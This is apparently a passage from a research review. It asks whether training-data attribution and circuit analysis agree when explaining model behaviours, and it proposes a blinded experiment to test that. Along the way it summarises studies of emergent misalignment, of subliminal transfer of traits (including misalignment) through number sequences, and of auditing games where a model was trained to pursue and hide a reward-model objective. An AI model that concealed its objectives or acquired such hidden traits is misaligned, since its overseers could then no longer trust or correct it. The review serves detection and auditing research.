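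Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) applies the same idea to real preference data. It records which of the model's internal concepts distinguish accepted answers from rejected ones, and predicts which behaviours training will strengthen. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the models learned. The researchers also used them to find problems that few people would think to test for, such as flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions, which was harder to remove than to find.

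Goodfire argues that using a language model to read the data gives only a guess about what another model will learn from it, while internal concepts allow a direct measurement. To test their method, the researchers planted references to goblins in the accepted answers. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and the method found and removed the cause. But a reader of the data could also have noticed the goblins. A harder test would plant a pattern that readers miss and check whether the internal concepts still reveal it.

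## Where have the two kinds of explanation agreed, and where have they diverged?

Only a handful of studies have explained the same behaviour through both a model's training data and its internals, then tested a prediction that links the two. The explanations agree most clearly on induction heads and diverge most clearly on emergent misalignment, where researchers found features that control the behaviour but could not reproduce it with the human-written text that activates those features.

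### Influence between repeated tokens

Retraining had shown that repetitive texts help induction heads form. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, asked when during training such texts matter. They used the Bayesian influence function, which defines the influence of an example $z$ on a metric $M$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_M(z) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z),\, M\big).$$

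The researchers take the covariance over many versions of the model with slightly different parameters, which they get by taking many small steps from a saved checkpoint. Each step moves the parameters downhill on the training loss, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together across the versions, they depend on the same aspects of the parameters, so extra training on one should also lower the loss on the other. A negative influence therefore means that training on one example helps the model on the other.

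Lee and colleagues predict that influence can peak while a new mechanism is forming. A simplified form of their argument, with invented numbers, supposes that half of the sampled versions of a model can copy and half can't. Across four versions, the repeated tokens in one sequence have losses of 2, 2, 6 and 6, and those in another have losses of 3, 3, 7 and 7. In each version, both losses are 2 above their means or both are 2 below, so the covariance is 4 and the influence is −4. If only a tenth of the versions could copy, the covariance would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 × 4 = 1.44, and the influence would be weaker, at −1.44.

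Researchers trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They also made synthetic sequences in which the second half repeats a random first half, with no tokens shared between sequences. If the model learns one general mechanism for copying, the influence between the second halves of different sequences should surge as the induction heads form. This influence did surge, just after the heads' induction scores began to rise. Influence involving the first halves stayed low throughout.

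The two measurements are partly independent because the influence measure uses losses and the induction score uses attention, so a mistake in defining one wouldn't carry over to the other. But both come from the same checkpoints and respond to repetition. Any copying mechanism would make the losses on different repeated sequences move together, even if it didn't involve attention heads. The surge is therefore stronger evidence that the model learned to copy at that point in training than that these heads do the copying. A graph of copying accuracy might have shown the timing just as well. The surge also doesn't show which training texts were responsible, because the synthetic sequences weren't training data.

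A further experiment, on a 3-million-parameter model, provides better evidence. The researchers quadrupled the weight of tokens that continue a repeated pair during a single 500-step window of training. They predicted that this would help most when the influence between such tokens was most strongly negative. In an ordinary run, that influence fell slowly for 2,000 steps and then quickly. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the induction heads or stopped stable ones from forming, and extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference. When the window began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the heads formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about step 7,000.

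In this experiment, a measurement of how training data influenced one model predicted how changes in the data would affect attention heads in other models, and the prediction could easily have been wrong. Ranking the texts only at the end of training could not have predicted that the same texts would help at one stage and hinder at another. But all the models had the same initial weights and data order, so the experiment doesn't show how much these effects vary between random seeds.

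The sign of an influence can change in simpler networks too. Lee and colleagues trained a tiny network to learn the properties of eight plants and animals. The dog example first helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals, then hindered it when the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar influence curve. This match is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers showed results for the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining.

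### Choosing data to change a circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used similar sampling to predict how a change in the data would change an attention head. Their metric is the head's slack, the average rise in the model's loss when only that head's parameters vary. The covariance between this rise and the loss on a particular token, with its sign reversed, gives the head's susceptibility to that token. If the matrix $\chi$ has a row for each head and a column for each token, then

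$$d\mu = \chi\, dh,$$

where $dh$ is a small change in the weights of the tokens and $d\mu$ is the predicted change in the heads' slack. To find data that should produce a desired change, they run the equation backwards:

$$dh = \chi^{+} d\mu.$$

The pseudoinverse $\chi^{+}$ picks the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. Suppose head A has a susceptibility of 2 to repetitive text and 0 to lists, while head B has susceptibilities of 0 and 0.5. Changing head A by one unit takes half a unit of repetitive text, and changing head B by one unit takes two units of lists. The prediction for head B is less reliable because it requires a larger change in the data, and the equation is accurate only for small changes.

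In a 3-million-parameter model with 16 heads, the second-strongest pattern in this matrix linked repeated token pairs to the induction heads. Wang and Murfet multiplied the training weight of the tokens most strongly associated with the pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. Induction heads almost never formed when the multiplier was 0, and they formed earlier and became stronger when it was 2 or 4. Models trained with ordinary weights typically had one induction head, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

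The researchers measured the heads by their attention, which the equation doesn't use, so the result could have contradicted the prediction. But the prediction was fairly safe, because anyone who knew what induction heads do would expect them to need repeated text, and earlier researchers had identified this pattern partly by checking it against known induction heads.

The intervention was also less precise than "changing a circuit" suggests. The pattern contrasts repeated pairs with word endings, and it contrasts induction heads with the rest of the model. Setting the tokens' weight to zero also changed the heads' susceptibility to word parts, numbers and opening brackets. None of the four settings reweighted random tokens, but the random-removal control of Şahin and colleagues makes it unlikely that a general loss of training signal explains the result.

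In a separate, more demanding experiment, small networks learned to tell correctly nested bracket sequences, such as "(()())", from incorrect ones. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting each type of bracket. Its answers to the omitted sequences show which rule it learned.

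The theory behind the method predicts that training will favour the less complex of two equally accurate solutions, meaning the one whose parameters can change more with little loss of accuracy. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would make one rule more complex without affecting the other. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. A network that counts scores near 0 on the omitted sequences, and one that checks nesting scores near 1.

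| Training data | Average score on omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With examples meant to make nesting more complex | 0.004 |
| With examples meant to make counting more complex | 0.497 |

Both changes shifted the networks in the predicted direction. But when the researchers measured the complexity of the two rules, they found that only the examples aimed at nesting had worked as intended. The examples aimed at counting had simplified both rules, nesting more than counting. The networks moved towards nesting for a reason the method had not predicted. If the researchers had measured only the final behaviour, they would have counted this shift as support for a partly wrong explanation.

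Wang and Murfet also cite a looser kind of agreement. Earlier researchers grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and half of the groups matched SAE features from a 70-million-parameter one. The unmatched groups could reflect a fault in either method or a real difference between the two models.

### Concepts that survived without their top examples

An early attempt to trace an internal representation to training data gave a negative result. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a probe to recognise a concept, such as "snake", from the activity in one layer, then used TRAK to rank the training images by their influence on the probe's output. The rankings looked sensible, with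 snake-like textures at the top for an early layer and whole snakes for deeper layers.

If these images had taught the network the concept, probes for that concept should be less accurate once the network is retrained without them. Konz and colleagues removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images from a training set of roughly 128,000, retrained the networks and trained new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change, and the researchers conclude that networks learn a concept from many examples, none of which is essential.

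That may be right, since most images of a concept had similar attribution scores. But TRAK may also have ranked the images badly, and the researchers tried no other attribution method. The probe was also a weak test, because they trained each new probe on the original set of concept images, including any they had removed from the network's training data. The probe could therefore relearn the concept as long as the network passed on enough visual information, and even a random network passes on some. The other concept, a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, had only 20 test images, too few to detect a modest change.

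Retraining would test the attribution better if the researchers also measured how the network uses the concept. This was possible in the later work on induction heads because a head's contribution to the next token is easy to measure.

### Villains on the web and misaligned models

Vetter and colleagues tested a longer chain of predictions in their study of emergent misalignment. For the mechanistic part, they compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with the same models fine-tuned on good advice, looking for SAE features that were more active in the misaligned versions. They chose 126 of these features across four models. Most had descriptions that suggested jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), manipulation or sarcasm.

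Steering towards 25 of these features produced misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or evil assistant. Steering towards it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Steering away from it cut the misalignment rate of the model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice from 35% to 5.4%.

The researchers also steered 50 random features in each of three smaller models, drawn from the same lists of features that had become more active. Their best misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less in every model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features, so steering in just any direction probably wouldn't have had the same effect. How much a feature's activity had risen during fine-tuning didn't predict how well steering worked, so ranking features by that rise alone would not have found the important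 ones.

For the data analysis, the researchers ranked the web documents by how strongly each activated a feature on average. The search found stories of villains and domination, as well as mocking texts on many subjects, which activated the features for sarcasm. They linked the two kinds of explanation by predicting that fine-tuning the model on a feature's top-ranked documents would strengthen the feature and thereby make the model misaligned.

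The prediction about the features largely held. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features, 21 of the features became more active, and eight of these increases were among the 200 largest. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since training a model to write stories about villains should make a feature for villains more active. Fine-tuning on random documents for comparison would show how much of the increase comes from training on web text in general.

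To test for misalignment, they took the top documents for three features and had language models write a matching question for each document and reformat the document as the answer. The models were told to preserve its content and tone. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new question-and-answer pairs that used each document only as a starting point. They repeated both procedures with random documents. The table shows the results with 1,000 examples at two learning rates. Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers, then the share of incoherent ones.

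| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B, 0.00001 | Gemma 2 9B, 0.0001 | Gemma 3 27B, 0.00001 | Gemma 3 27B, 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, chosen by feature | 0.4%, 46.5% | 2.3%, 73.3% | 2.5%, 20.0% | 4.6%, 32.1% |
| Human text, random | 0.4%, 50.0% | 3.8%, 66.3% | 1.4%, 20.8% | 1.7%, 37.1% |
| Synthetic pairs, from chosen text | 2.1%, 4.6% | 6.3%, 16.3% | 2.1%, 4.6% | 10.4%, 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs, from random text | 0.8%, 9.2% | 3.8%, 9.2% | 0.8%, 8.3% | 4.0%, 8.8% |

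The human documents never produced much misalignment without also making many answers incoherent, but synthetic pairs based on the chosen documents did. These pairs also produced more misalignment than pairs based on random documents in all four columns (5.2% versus 2.3% across the columns). Vetter and colleagues warn that their statistical test treats the answers as independent, although the answers came from only eight questions and from models trained with one fixed seed.

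The comparison with random documents also has a confound that more seeds would not remove. The researchers started with 50,000 documents per feature and narrowed them down with a language model that scored their quality and how far they normalised harmful behaviour. They seem not to have filtered the random documents this way, because they sampled 1,100 and used all of them. Some of the extra misalignment may therefore come from the scoring rather than the SAE feature. Using the same scores to select documents from a random pool would show how much the feature adds.

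Both models became more misaligned when trained on pairs from Gemma 3's feature than on pairs from Gemma 2's (up to 10.8% compared with 7.1% in Gemma 2, and 10.4% compared with 5.8% in Gemma 3). The set of documents mattered more than whether they matched a feature of the model being trained.

### Why did the human documents fail?

One explanation is that the documents had the wrong format. These models had learned to answer questions, and a blog post or character description reads differently from an assistant's answer even after reformatting. The high rates of incoherence support this, but they also make the failure harder to interpret, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. In Gemma 2 at the higher learning rate, only about a quarter of the answers were coherent enough to count.

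At the lower learning rate, even the synthetic pairs produced only about 2% misalignment, and in Gemma 3 the human documents produced no less. The two kinds of data differ clearly only at the higher rate, where the human documents also damaged the models most. An intermediate rate worked well for the synthetic pairs, but the study reports no results for human documents at that rate. The experiment shows that this way of training on human text failed, but it doesn't rule out that human text can cause emergent misalignment.

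The synthetic pairs also differ from the documents in both format and phrasing, since they are direct answers written by a language model. Vetter and colleagues suggest testing human-written answers with the same content, which would separate the two effects.

The stand-in corpus is a weaker explanation. It limits claims about where the features came from, but it matters less for the fine-tuning result, because the researchers trained the models directly on the documents they had found.

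The retrieval method is a more likely cause. A news report that condemns a cult leader might activate a feature for domination as strongly as one of the leader's own speeches, though training on the two would probably affect a model differently. The vector filter in *Concept Influence* has the same weakness. Vetter and colleagues accept that their retrieval is correlational. Ranking the same documents by their estimated influence on the feature would be closer to data attribution, though those estimates also have faults.

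The researchers also suggest that the models already have a villainous persona from pre-training, and that fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role. Harmful answers to users' questions would do this because the assistant is the one behaving badly, whereas the villain in a story is someone else. This would explain why steering works, why villain stories strengthen the features without causing much misalignment, and why synthetic answers succeed. If the suggestion is right, the data explanation and the feature explanation were about different events. The web documents may resemble what formed the persona, while the harmful advice taught the model when to use it.

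### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The villain stories mostly failed to produce misalignment, though they looked like a plausible cause. In subliminal learning, by contrast, training data that look irrelevant do change the model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that prefers owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The paper, published in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also reports that misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way.

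The transfer works when the teacher and student share a base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight tasks beyond numbers. Nature Asia notes a limitation in its summary of the published paper: most traits studied so far are simple preferences.

A person who reads the most influential sequences will learn nothing about owls. Data attribution might still find these sequences, because it scores examples by their estimated effect, not their meaning. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models and three animals per model. They ranked the training data with gradient similarity and with EK-FAC, the version of the influence function that Grosse and colleagues used. They then trained student models on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked parts.

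In one model that acquired a preference for dogs, the 10% of tokens ranked highest by EK-FAC produced as strong a preference as the full dataset. EK-FAC separated the data much less clearly for elephants in the same model, and the researchers found no consistent explanation. Ranking whole sequences was usually less effective than ranking tokens, probably for the same reason that Yu and colleagues found with invented facts. Gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

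They compared these rankings with divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Earlier researchers had found that hiding these tokens during training removes most of the transfer. EK-FAC's top 10% contained only 20% of the divergence tokens for dogs, twice the share expected by chance, but still reproduced the full effect. In two of the three models, most of its success came from the divergence tokens it found. Two correct explanations of the same transfer can therefore include largely different tokens, so low overlap between rankings doesn't show that one of them is wrong.

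### What happens inside the student?

The internal explanation is clearest when the teacher gets its trait from steering. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a student trained on such a teacher's output always learns the teacher's steering vector, even when the trait doesn't appear in the student's behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the same match between student and steering vector in two other models. The change in the student's activity resembled the teacher's vector most closely at the layer where they had applied it.

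Hadley and Gultepe got a different result when the teacher got its trait from a system prompt telling it to love the animal. The students still acquired the preference, almost completely in one model, but their activity hardly resembled the animal's vector. Steering vectors trained on the same data didn't reliably transfer the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, however, treats ordinary subliminal learning as a special case of learning a vector, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier evidence that a steering vector approximates a system prompt well. These internal explanations conflict, but Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from the request "Tell me about" each animal and tried training new ones at only one layer per model, so a different vector or layer might have worked.

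Their most useful result for data attribution comes from the original model, before any training on the teacher's numbers. The model's average activity on those numbers contained no detectable trace of the animal. Its gradients did contain a trace when the teacher was steered, clearly in one model and weakly in the other, but not when the teacher was prompted. A search by activation, like the one for villain stories, would probably find nothing here, but gradient methods would sometimes have a signal to use.

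*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) offers a possible reason why the choice of gradient method matters so much. An error almost invisible in the gradient at one point can dominate the direction the student ends up learning. Rescaling the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, an approximation of the curvature, substantially corrected that direction. EK-FAC, unlike gradient similarity, uses a similar correction, which is consistent with its greater success in filtering.

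The numbers may have no hidden meaning. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in the other. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it relied on a meaningful association, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that accidental connections in the weights carry the trait, which would also explain why teacher and student need the same starting point. They tried only one version of this experiment and don't regard it as proof.

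Internal analysis can identify the trait even when reading the data can't. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports identifying it from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. Researchers still need attribution to find which sequences were responsible, and they have to check it by retraining because reading the sequences gives no clues. This check is useful because such clues can be misleading, as the villain stories show.

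### Do failures go unreported?

Published cases can't show how often the two kinds of explanation agree, because researchers may publish successes more often than failures. Suppose they test 20 predictions that link the two, and half hold. If they publish nine of the ten successes and three of the ten failures, 75% of the published cases will show agreement. Failed predictions are also hard to write up, because the fault could lie in the ranking of the data, the account of the mechanism or the prediction that connects them.

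Researchers publish some failures. Konz and colleagues reported that removing the top images changed nothing, Vetter and colleagues reported that human documents didn't work, and Weckbecker and colleagues put "Not Reliably" in their title. But each group also had something positive to report. Konz and colleagues presented their null result as evidence that concepts are robust, and Vetter and colleagues had strong results from steering. A study in which neither the ranking nor the steering worked would have been much harder to publish.

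The choice of behaviour introduces a bias that is easier to see, because both of the main agreements concern induction heads, whose function researchers already understood and whose connection with repeated text was obvious in advance. The results from Lee and colleagues and from Wang and Murfet are also not fully independent confirmations. Both teams relied on the same theory and similar sampling, tested their interventions on language models of the same size, and included researchers from the same organisation, Timaeus.

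The failures come from behaviours that researchers understand less well. The methods may be less accurate there, or researchers who already know how a mechanism works may find it easier to choose a linking prediction that will succeed. In either case, the agreement on induction heads is a poor guide to how often the two methods would agree about a behaviour whose cause nobody knows.

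## What experiment would settle the question?

An experiment would answer the question directly if it compared how often explanations are right when both data attribution and circuit analysis support them with how often they are right when only one does. Both conditions would need the same amount of computation and analysts' time. None of the studies so far has made this comparison.

The experiment should compare combined explanations with explanations from a single method given the same budget. Suppose combined explanations pass their tests 75% of the time. If analysts used the whole budget on data attribution, with more random seeds and better curvature estimates, and their explanations passed 78% of the time, combining would not be worthwhile. The retraining tests of chained methods did not include this comparison.

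Requiring both methods to support an explanation also means accepting fewer explanations than requiring support from only one. In the earlier probability example, one method supports 45% of all explanations, while both support only 25.5%. A single method could accept about as few if it kept only the quarter of explanations in which it had the most confidence. A fair experiment would therefore compare a single method with the combination when both accept the same number of explanations.

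### Planted causes and decoys

Researchers could train several hundred small language models, each with a habit planted through its training data. For example, they might train one model on 500 documents that lead it to recommend tea whenever someone mentions rain. Analysts would then judge candidate explanations of the form "these documents taught the model this habit through these attention heads." A false candidate might name the wrong documents or the wrong heads. A false candidate that is harder to detect would name the right documents, along with heads that the habit needs but that learned nothing from those documents.

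To score the candidates, researchers need to know the true mechanism. In some models, they can set it in advance by letting only certain heads learn from the planted documents and blocking those documents' gradients everywhere else. In others, they can train without this restriction and identify the mechanism afterwards by ablation. The unrestricted models are more natural, but keeping only those where ablation gives a clear answer would favour circuit analysis. The experiment therefore needs both kinds.

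Some candidates should be decoys, chosen so that an approximation shared by both methods causes errors in both. Saturated units, or duplicated documents combined with backup heads, should make both methods miss a real cause. A unit with a steep slope that soon flattens out can make both overestimate a weak cause. Researchers should pair each decoy with a nearly identical candidate that lacks the misleading feature, so that they can tell whether the approximation caused the error.

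### Who gets access to what

The analysts, who could be people or AI agents, would not know which candidates are true. One group would get the training data, a second the model's internals, a third both, and a fourth neither. All four groups could chat with the model.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) shows why the group with neither kind of access matters. The researchers trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. AI agents saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some cases they also saw the output of one tool for examining the model's internals. When a model had learned to explain its rule accurately, asking it to explain its decisions worked at least as well as any of these tools. When it had learned to give no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by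 3 to 5 percentage points. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

They also prove a limit on how much an extra tool can help. If $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the correct answer, beyond what the analyst already has, the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

$$\sqrt{I/2}.$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, measured in nats. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. By the same reasoning, adding circuit analysis to data attribution can't improve the analyst's best possible accuracy if the circuit results can be predicted from what the analyst already knows.

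*Pando* is the closest existing design, but none of its agents had access to the training data. Knowing the planted rule shows which facts about the car matter, but it doesn't show which parts of the network process them.

The experiment has to measure the rate of agreement using pairs of analysts, one with the training data and one with the model's internals, who each get half the budget and never see each other's results. Analysts with both kinds of access can't provide this rate, because after reading the top-ranked documents they will tend to look for matching features. Their group tests the more practical question of whether combined access helps a single investigator.

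### What auditing games can show

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a small experiment of this practical kind. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model that graded its answers. Four teams with different access then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

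The game showed that blinded investigators, using SAEs among other techniques, can uncover a planted objective, but it can't show whether combining methods makes a conclusion more reliable. It involved one model and one objective, so differences in access can't be separated from differences in the teams' skill. Even if each team counted as an independent trial, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. The score also recorded only whether a team found the objective, not how often its methods agreed on something false. The same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

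Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied text prompts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others.

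Extra access sometimes made the agent worse. In runs where it read summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered model produced confessions to faults it didn't have. A poor result from the group with both data and internals could therefore mean the analysts used the evidence badly, even if the two methods' errors were independent. The pairs of separate analysts avoid this problem. AuditBench has no group with access to the training data either, so it can't test the combination.

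### Predictions before tests

Every analyst would record a verdict and a probability for each candidate before anyone ran a test. Bugaud proposes a similar sequence, called Predict-Intervene-Validate, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Researchers register a prediction and test it blind on new models, intervene on the proposed mechanism with proper controls, and then check whether the claim holds in a different setting without adjusting anything.

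Bugaud applied this to a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network. On 300 new models, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they caught 92.0% of the true cases. Of 15 hypotheses, 13 missed the preregistered thresholds. Without those thresholds, some of the 13 might have looked like findings. The pipeline tests one mechanistic claim across many models. To answer the question here, it would also need to compare methods and test a prediction involving the training data.

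Lin and Liu also want researchers to state, for each core assumption, how to test it, how the conclusion would change without it, or what result would count against it. In this experiment, researchers might record that the conclusion from a patching result fails if a backup head becomes active.

Researchers should publish all the verdicts, including those on candidates that nobody found interesting. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers, with a record of which claims depend on which evidence. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A later study found that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. A complete record would reduce the publication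 bias that makes existing successes hard to interpret. But the platform is still a proposal, and reviewers can't calculate an error rate from it until someone has tested the claims.

### Crossing the two interventions

Removing the documents and ablating the heads are both necessary tests, but a candidate can pass both and still be false. The documents might teach the habit through other parts of the network, while the named heads do something else that the habit requires. To test the connection, researchers could use the four-way comparison proposed earlier for induction heads, training with or without the documents while blocking either the named heads or random ones. With invented numbers, the share of rainy-day answers that recommend tea might be:

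| | With the documents | Without them | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads blocked | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Named heads blocked | 13% | 10% | 3 points |

Blocking the named heads removes 27 of the 30 points, so 90% of the documents' effect depends on them.

The result depends on how researchers block the heads. If they switch the heads off completely, the habit might fall to 2% with or without the documents, because the model can no longer express it. A more precise test leaves the heads working and blocks only the gradients that the planted documents send to them, so the heads can still learn from all the other data. If the documents then have no effect on the habit, they must have needed to change those heads to produce it.

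If the effect survives, the result is harder to interpret, because other heads may have learned the task instead. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small transformer with seven of the eight heads in its second layer switched off throughout training, leaving a different head on each time. Every head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together. In the model trained with all eight heads, removing the strongest one after training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Researchers would therefore have to check for replacement heads and repeat the test with those blocked too.

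### How noisy is retraining?

The linear datamodelling score is the usual retraining test for attribution methods, and ExPLAIND did poorly on it. For each test example, researchers calculate the rank correlation between the outputs the method predicts and those of models retrained on random subsets of the data, often half of it. They then average the correlations over many examples.

Training noise pulls this score towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for an ordinary correlation. If the true correlation is $\rho$ and researchers average $R$ training runs for each subset, they will measure about

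$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance caused by random seeds divided by the variance caused by the choice of data. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for another language model, BERT. If the true correlation is 0.5, a single run per subset would give about 0.24 for the image classifier, and the usual five runs about 0.39. For GPT-2, five runs would give 0.48. A low score can therefore reflect noisy retraining instead of poor attribution.

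Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least two models on each subset and using the difference between them to estimate the noise. This reproduced the standard five-run score with between a half and a fifth as many retrained models. A separate correction for using few subsets made 32 subsets as accurate as 96, and even four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%. But those results were averaged over 2,000 test images and used a collection with 40 trained models per subset, so they don't show that four retrained models can test an explanation of one habit.

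The number of runs needed to test a single habit depends on the size of the effect. Suppose removing the documents should change the habit by twice the standard deviation between random seeds, and researchers count any change of at least half that size as real. They would reach the wrong conclusion 24% of the time with one run on each version of the data, and about 6% of the time with five. The crossed test has four conditions, so five runs of each would require training 20 models per candidate.

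### Scoring the ablations

Ablation results vary between prompts, and researchers who keep checking them may stop testing when the results look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats each score as an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions, and provides confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results.

With a fixed number of runs and scores between 0 and 1, a simple bound requires

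$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs for a margin of $\varepsilon$ at confidence $1-\delta$. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs. Intervals that adapt to the variation in the scores can need far fewer. For a 13-head GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like "John gave a book to" with the right name, Asiaee showed in 357 runs that restoring the circuit recovers at least 95% of the behaviour on average. The simpler type of interval couldn't show this in 2,000 runs.

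These runs measure sample size in prompts, so 357 prompts on one model still provide only one case for the proposed experiment. The result also depends on the intervention. In one of Asiaee's tests, a compressed image classifier matched the original 99% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped with a value from another image. At a 50% chance, it matched only 69% of the time. Researchers would have to choose the intervention in advance so that they couldn't pick one that favours the result they want. Asiaee also notes that a precise estimate doesn't show that the explanation captures the right causal structure.

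### How many cases?

In the earlier probability example, an explanation that both methods support is right 75% of the time if their errors are independent, and 61% of the time if they share half their readings. To distinguish these rates, researchers count how many of the agreeing cases turn out to be right. They need enough cases to have an 80% chance of rejecting 61% when the true rate is 75%, and only a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is correct. The standard formula gives

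$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.61\times0.39}+0.84\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}}{0.75-0.61}\right)^2\approx 89.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Each square root is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result.

To get 89 cases in which both methods support the candidate, researchers would need to test about 350 candidates, because the methods would both support only 25.5% of them if they are independent. With 20 trained models for each candidate, the experiment would take about 7,000 models. That is plausible for small models, since the collections that Vary and colleagues used contain 12,000 image classifiers and 16,000 fine-tuned language models.

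If 6% of the verdicts from testing are wrong, the two measured rates shift to about 72% and 60%, and researchers need about 119 agreeing cases instead of 89. Cases from the same model or training recipe also tend to succeed or fail together. With four cases per recipe and a correlation of 0.2 between them, this alone raises the number needed from 89 to about 142.

Testing whether agreement between the methods is better than support from one method can be much harder. In the example, explanations supported by a single method are right 53% of the time. Distinguishing that from the 75% for explanations both methods support takes about 74 supported explanations in each group. But if the methods share half their readings, the 75% falls to 61%, and the experiment needs about 600 in each group. A small experiment could therefore miss a real benefit from agreement.

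The percentages also depend on which candidates the researchers choose. If half were true instead of 30%, the independent pair of methods would be right in 88% of the cases where they agree, and the pair that shares half its readings would be right in 79%. Researchers should therefore also report how much more often the methods agree on true candidates than on false ones. That ratio is 7.1 for the independent pair and 3.7 for the other pair, whatever the proportion of true candidates.

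### Estimating the correlation of errors

The false candidates show directly how often the two methods are wrong together. If the methods support a false candidate with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both support it with probability $p_{12}$, the correlation of their errors is

$$\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

In the example, each method supports 30% of false candidates. The correlation is zero if 9% of false candidates have support from both methods, and (0.195 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.5 if 19.5% do. About 245 of the 350 candidates are false, which is enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within roughly 0.12.

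Researchers should do this separately for true and false candidates. If they pool the two groups, the independent methods in the example will show a correlation of 0.21 only because both tend to support true candidates.

The designers should also leave the decoys out when they calculate this correlation, because decoys can inflate it. Suppose a fifth of the false candidates are decoys that always fool both methods, and the methods' errors on the rest are independent. The overall correlation would be 0.32, and adding more decoys would raise it further. Decoys can show whether a shared approximation can cause false agreement, but the designers need ordinary candidates to measure how often this happens.

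### Are planted causes too easy to find?

The main objection to this design is that success on planted causes may not carry over to natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this concern. It compares the activity of 33 models before and after fine-tuning, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent given these differences did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces.

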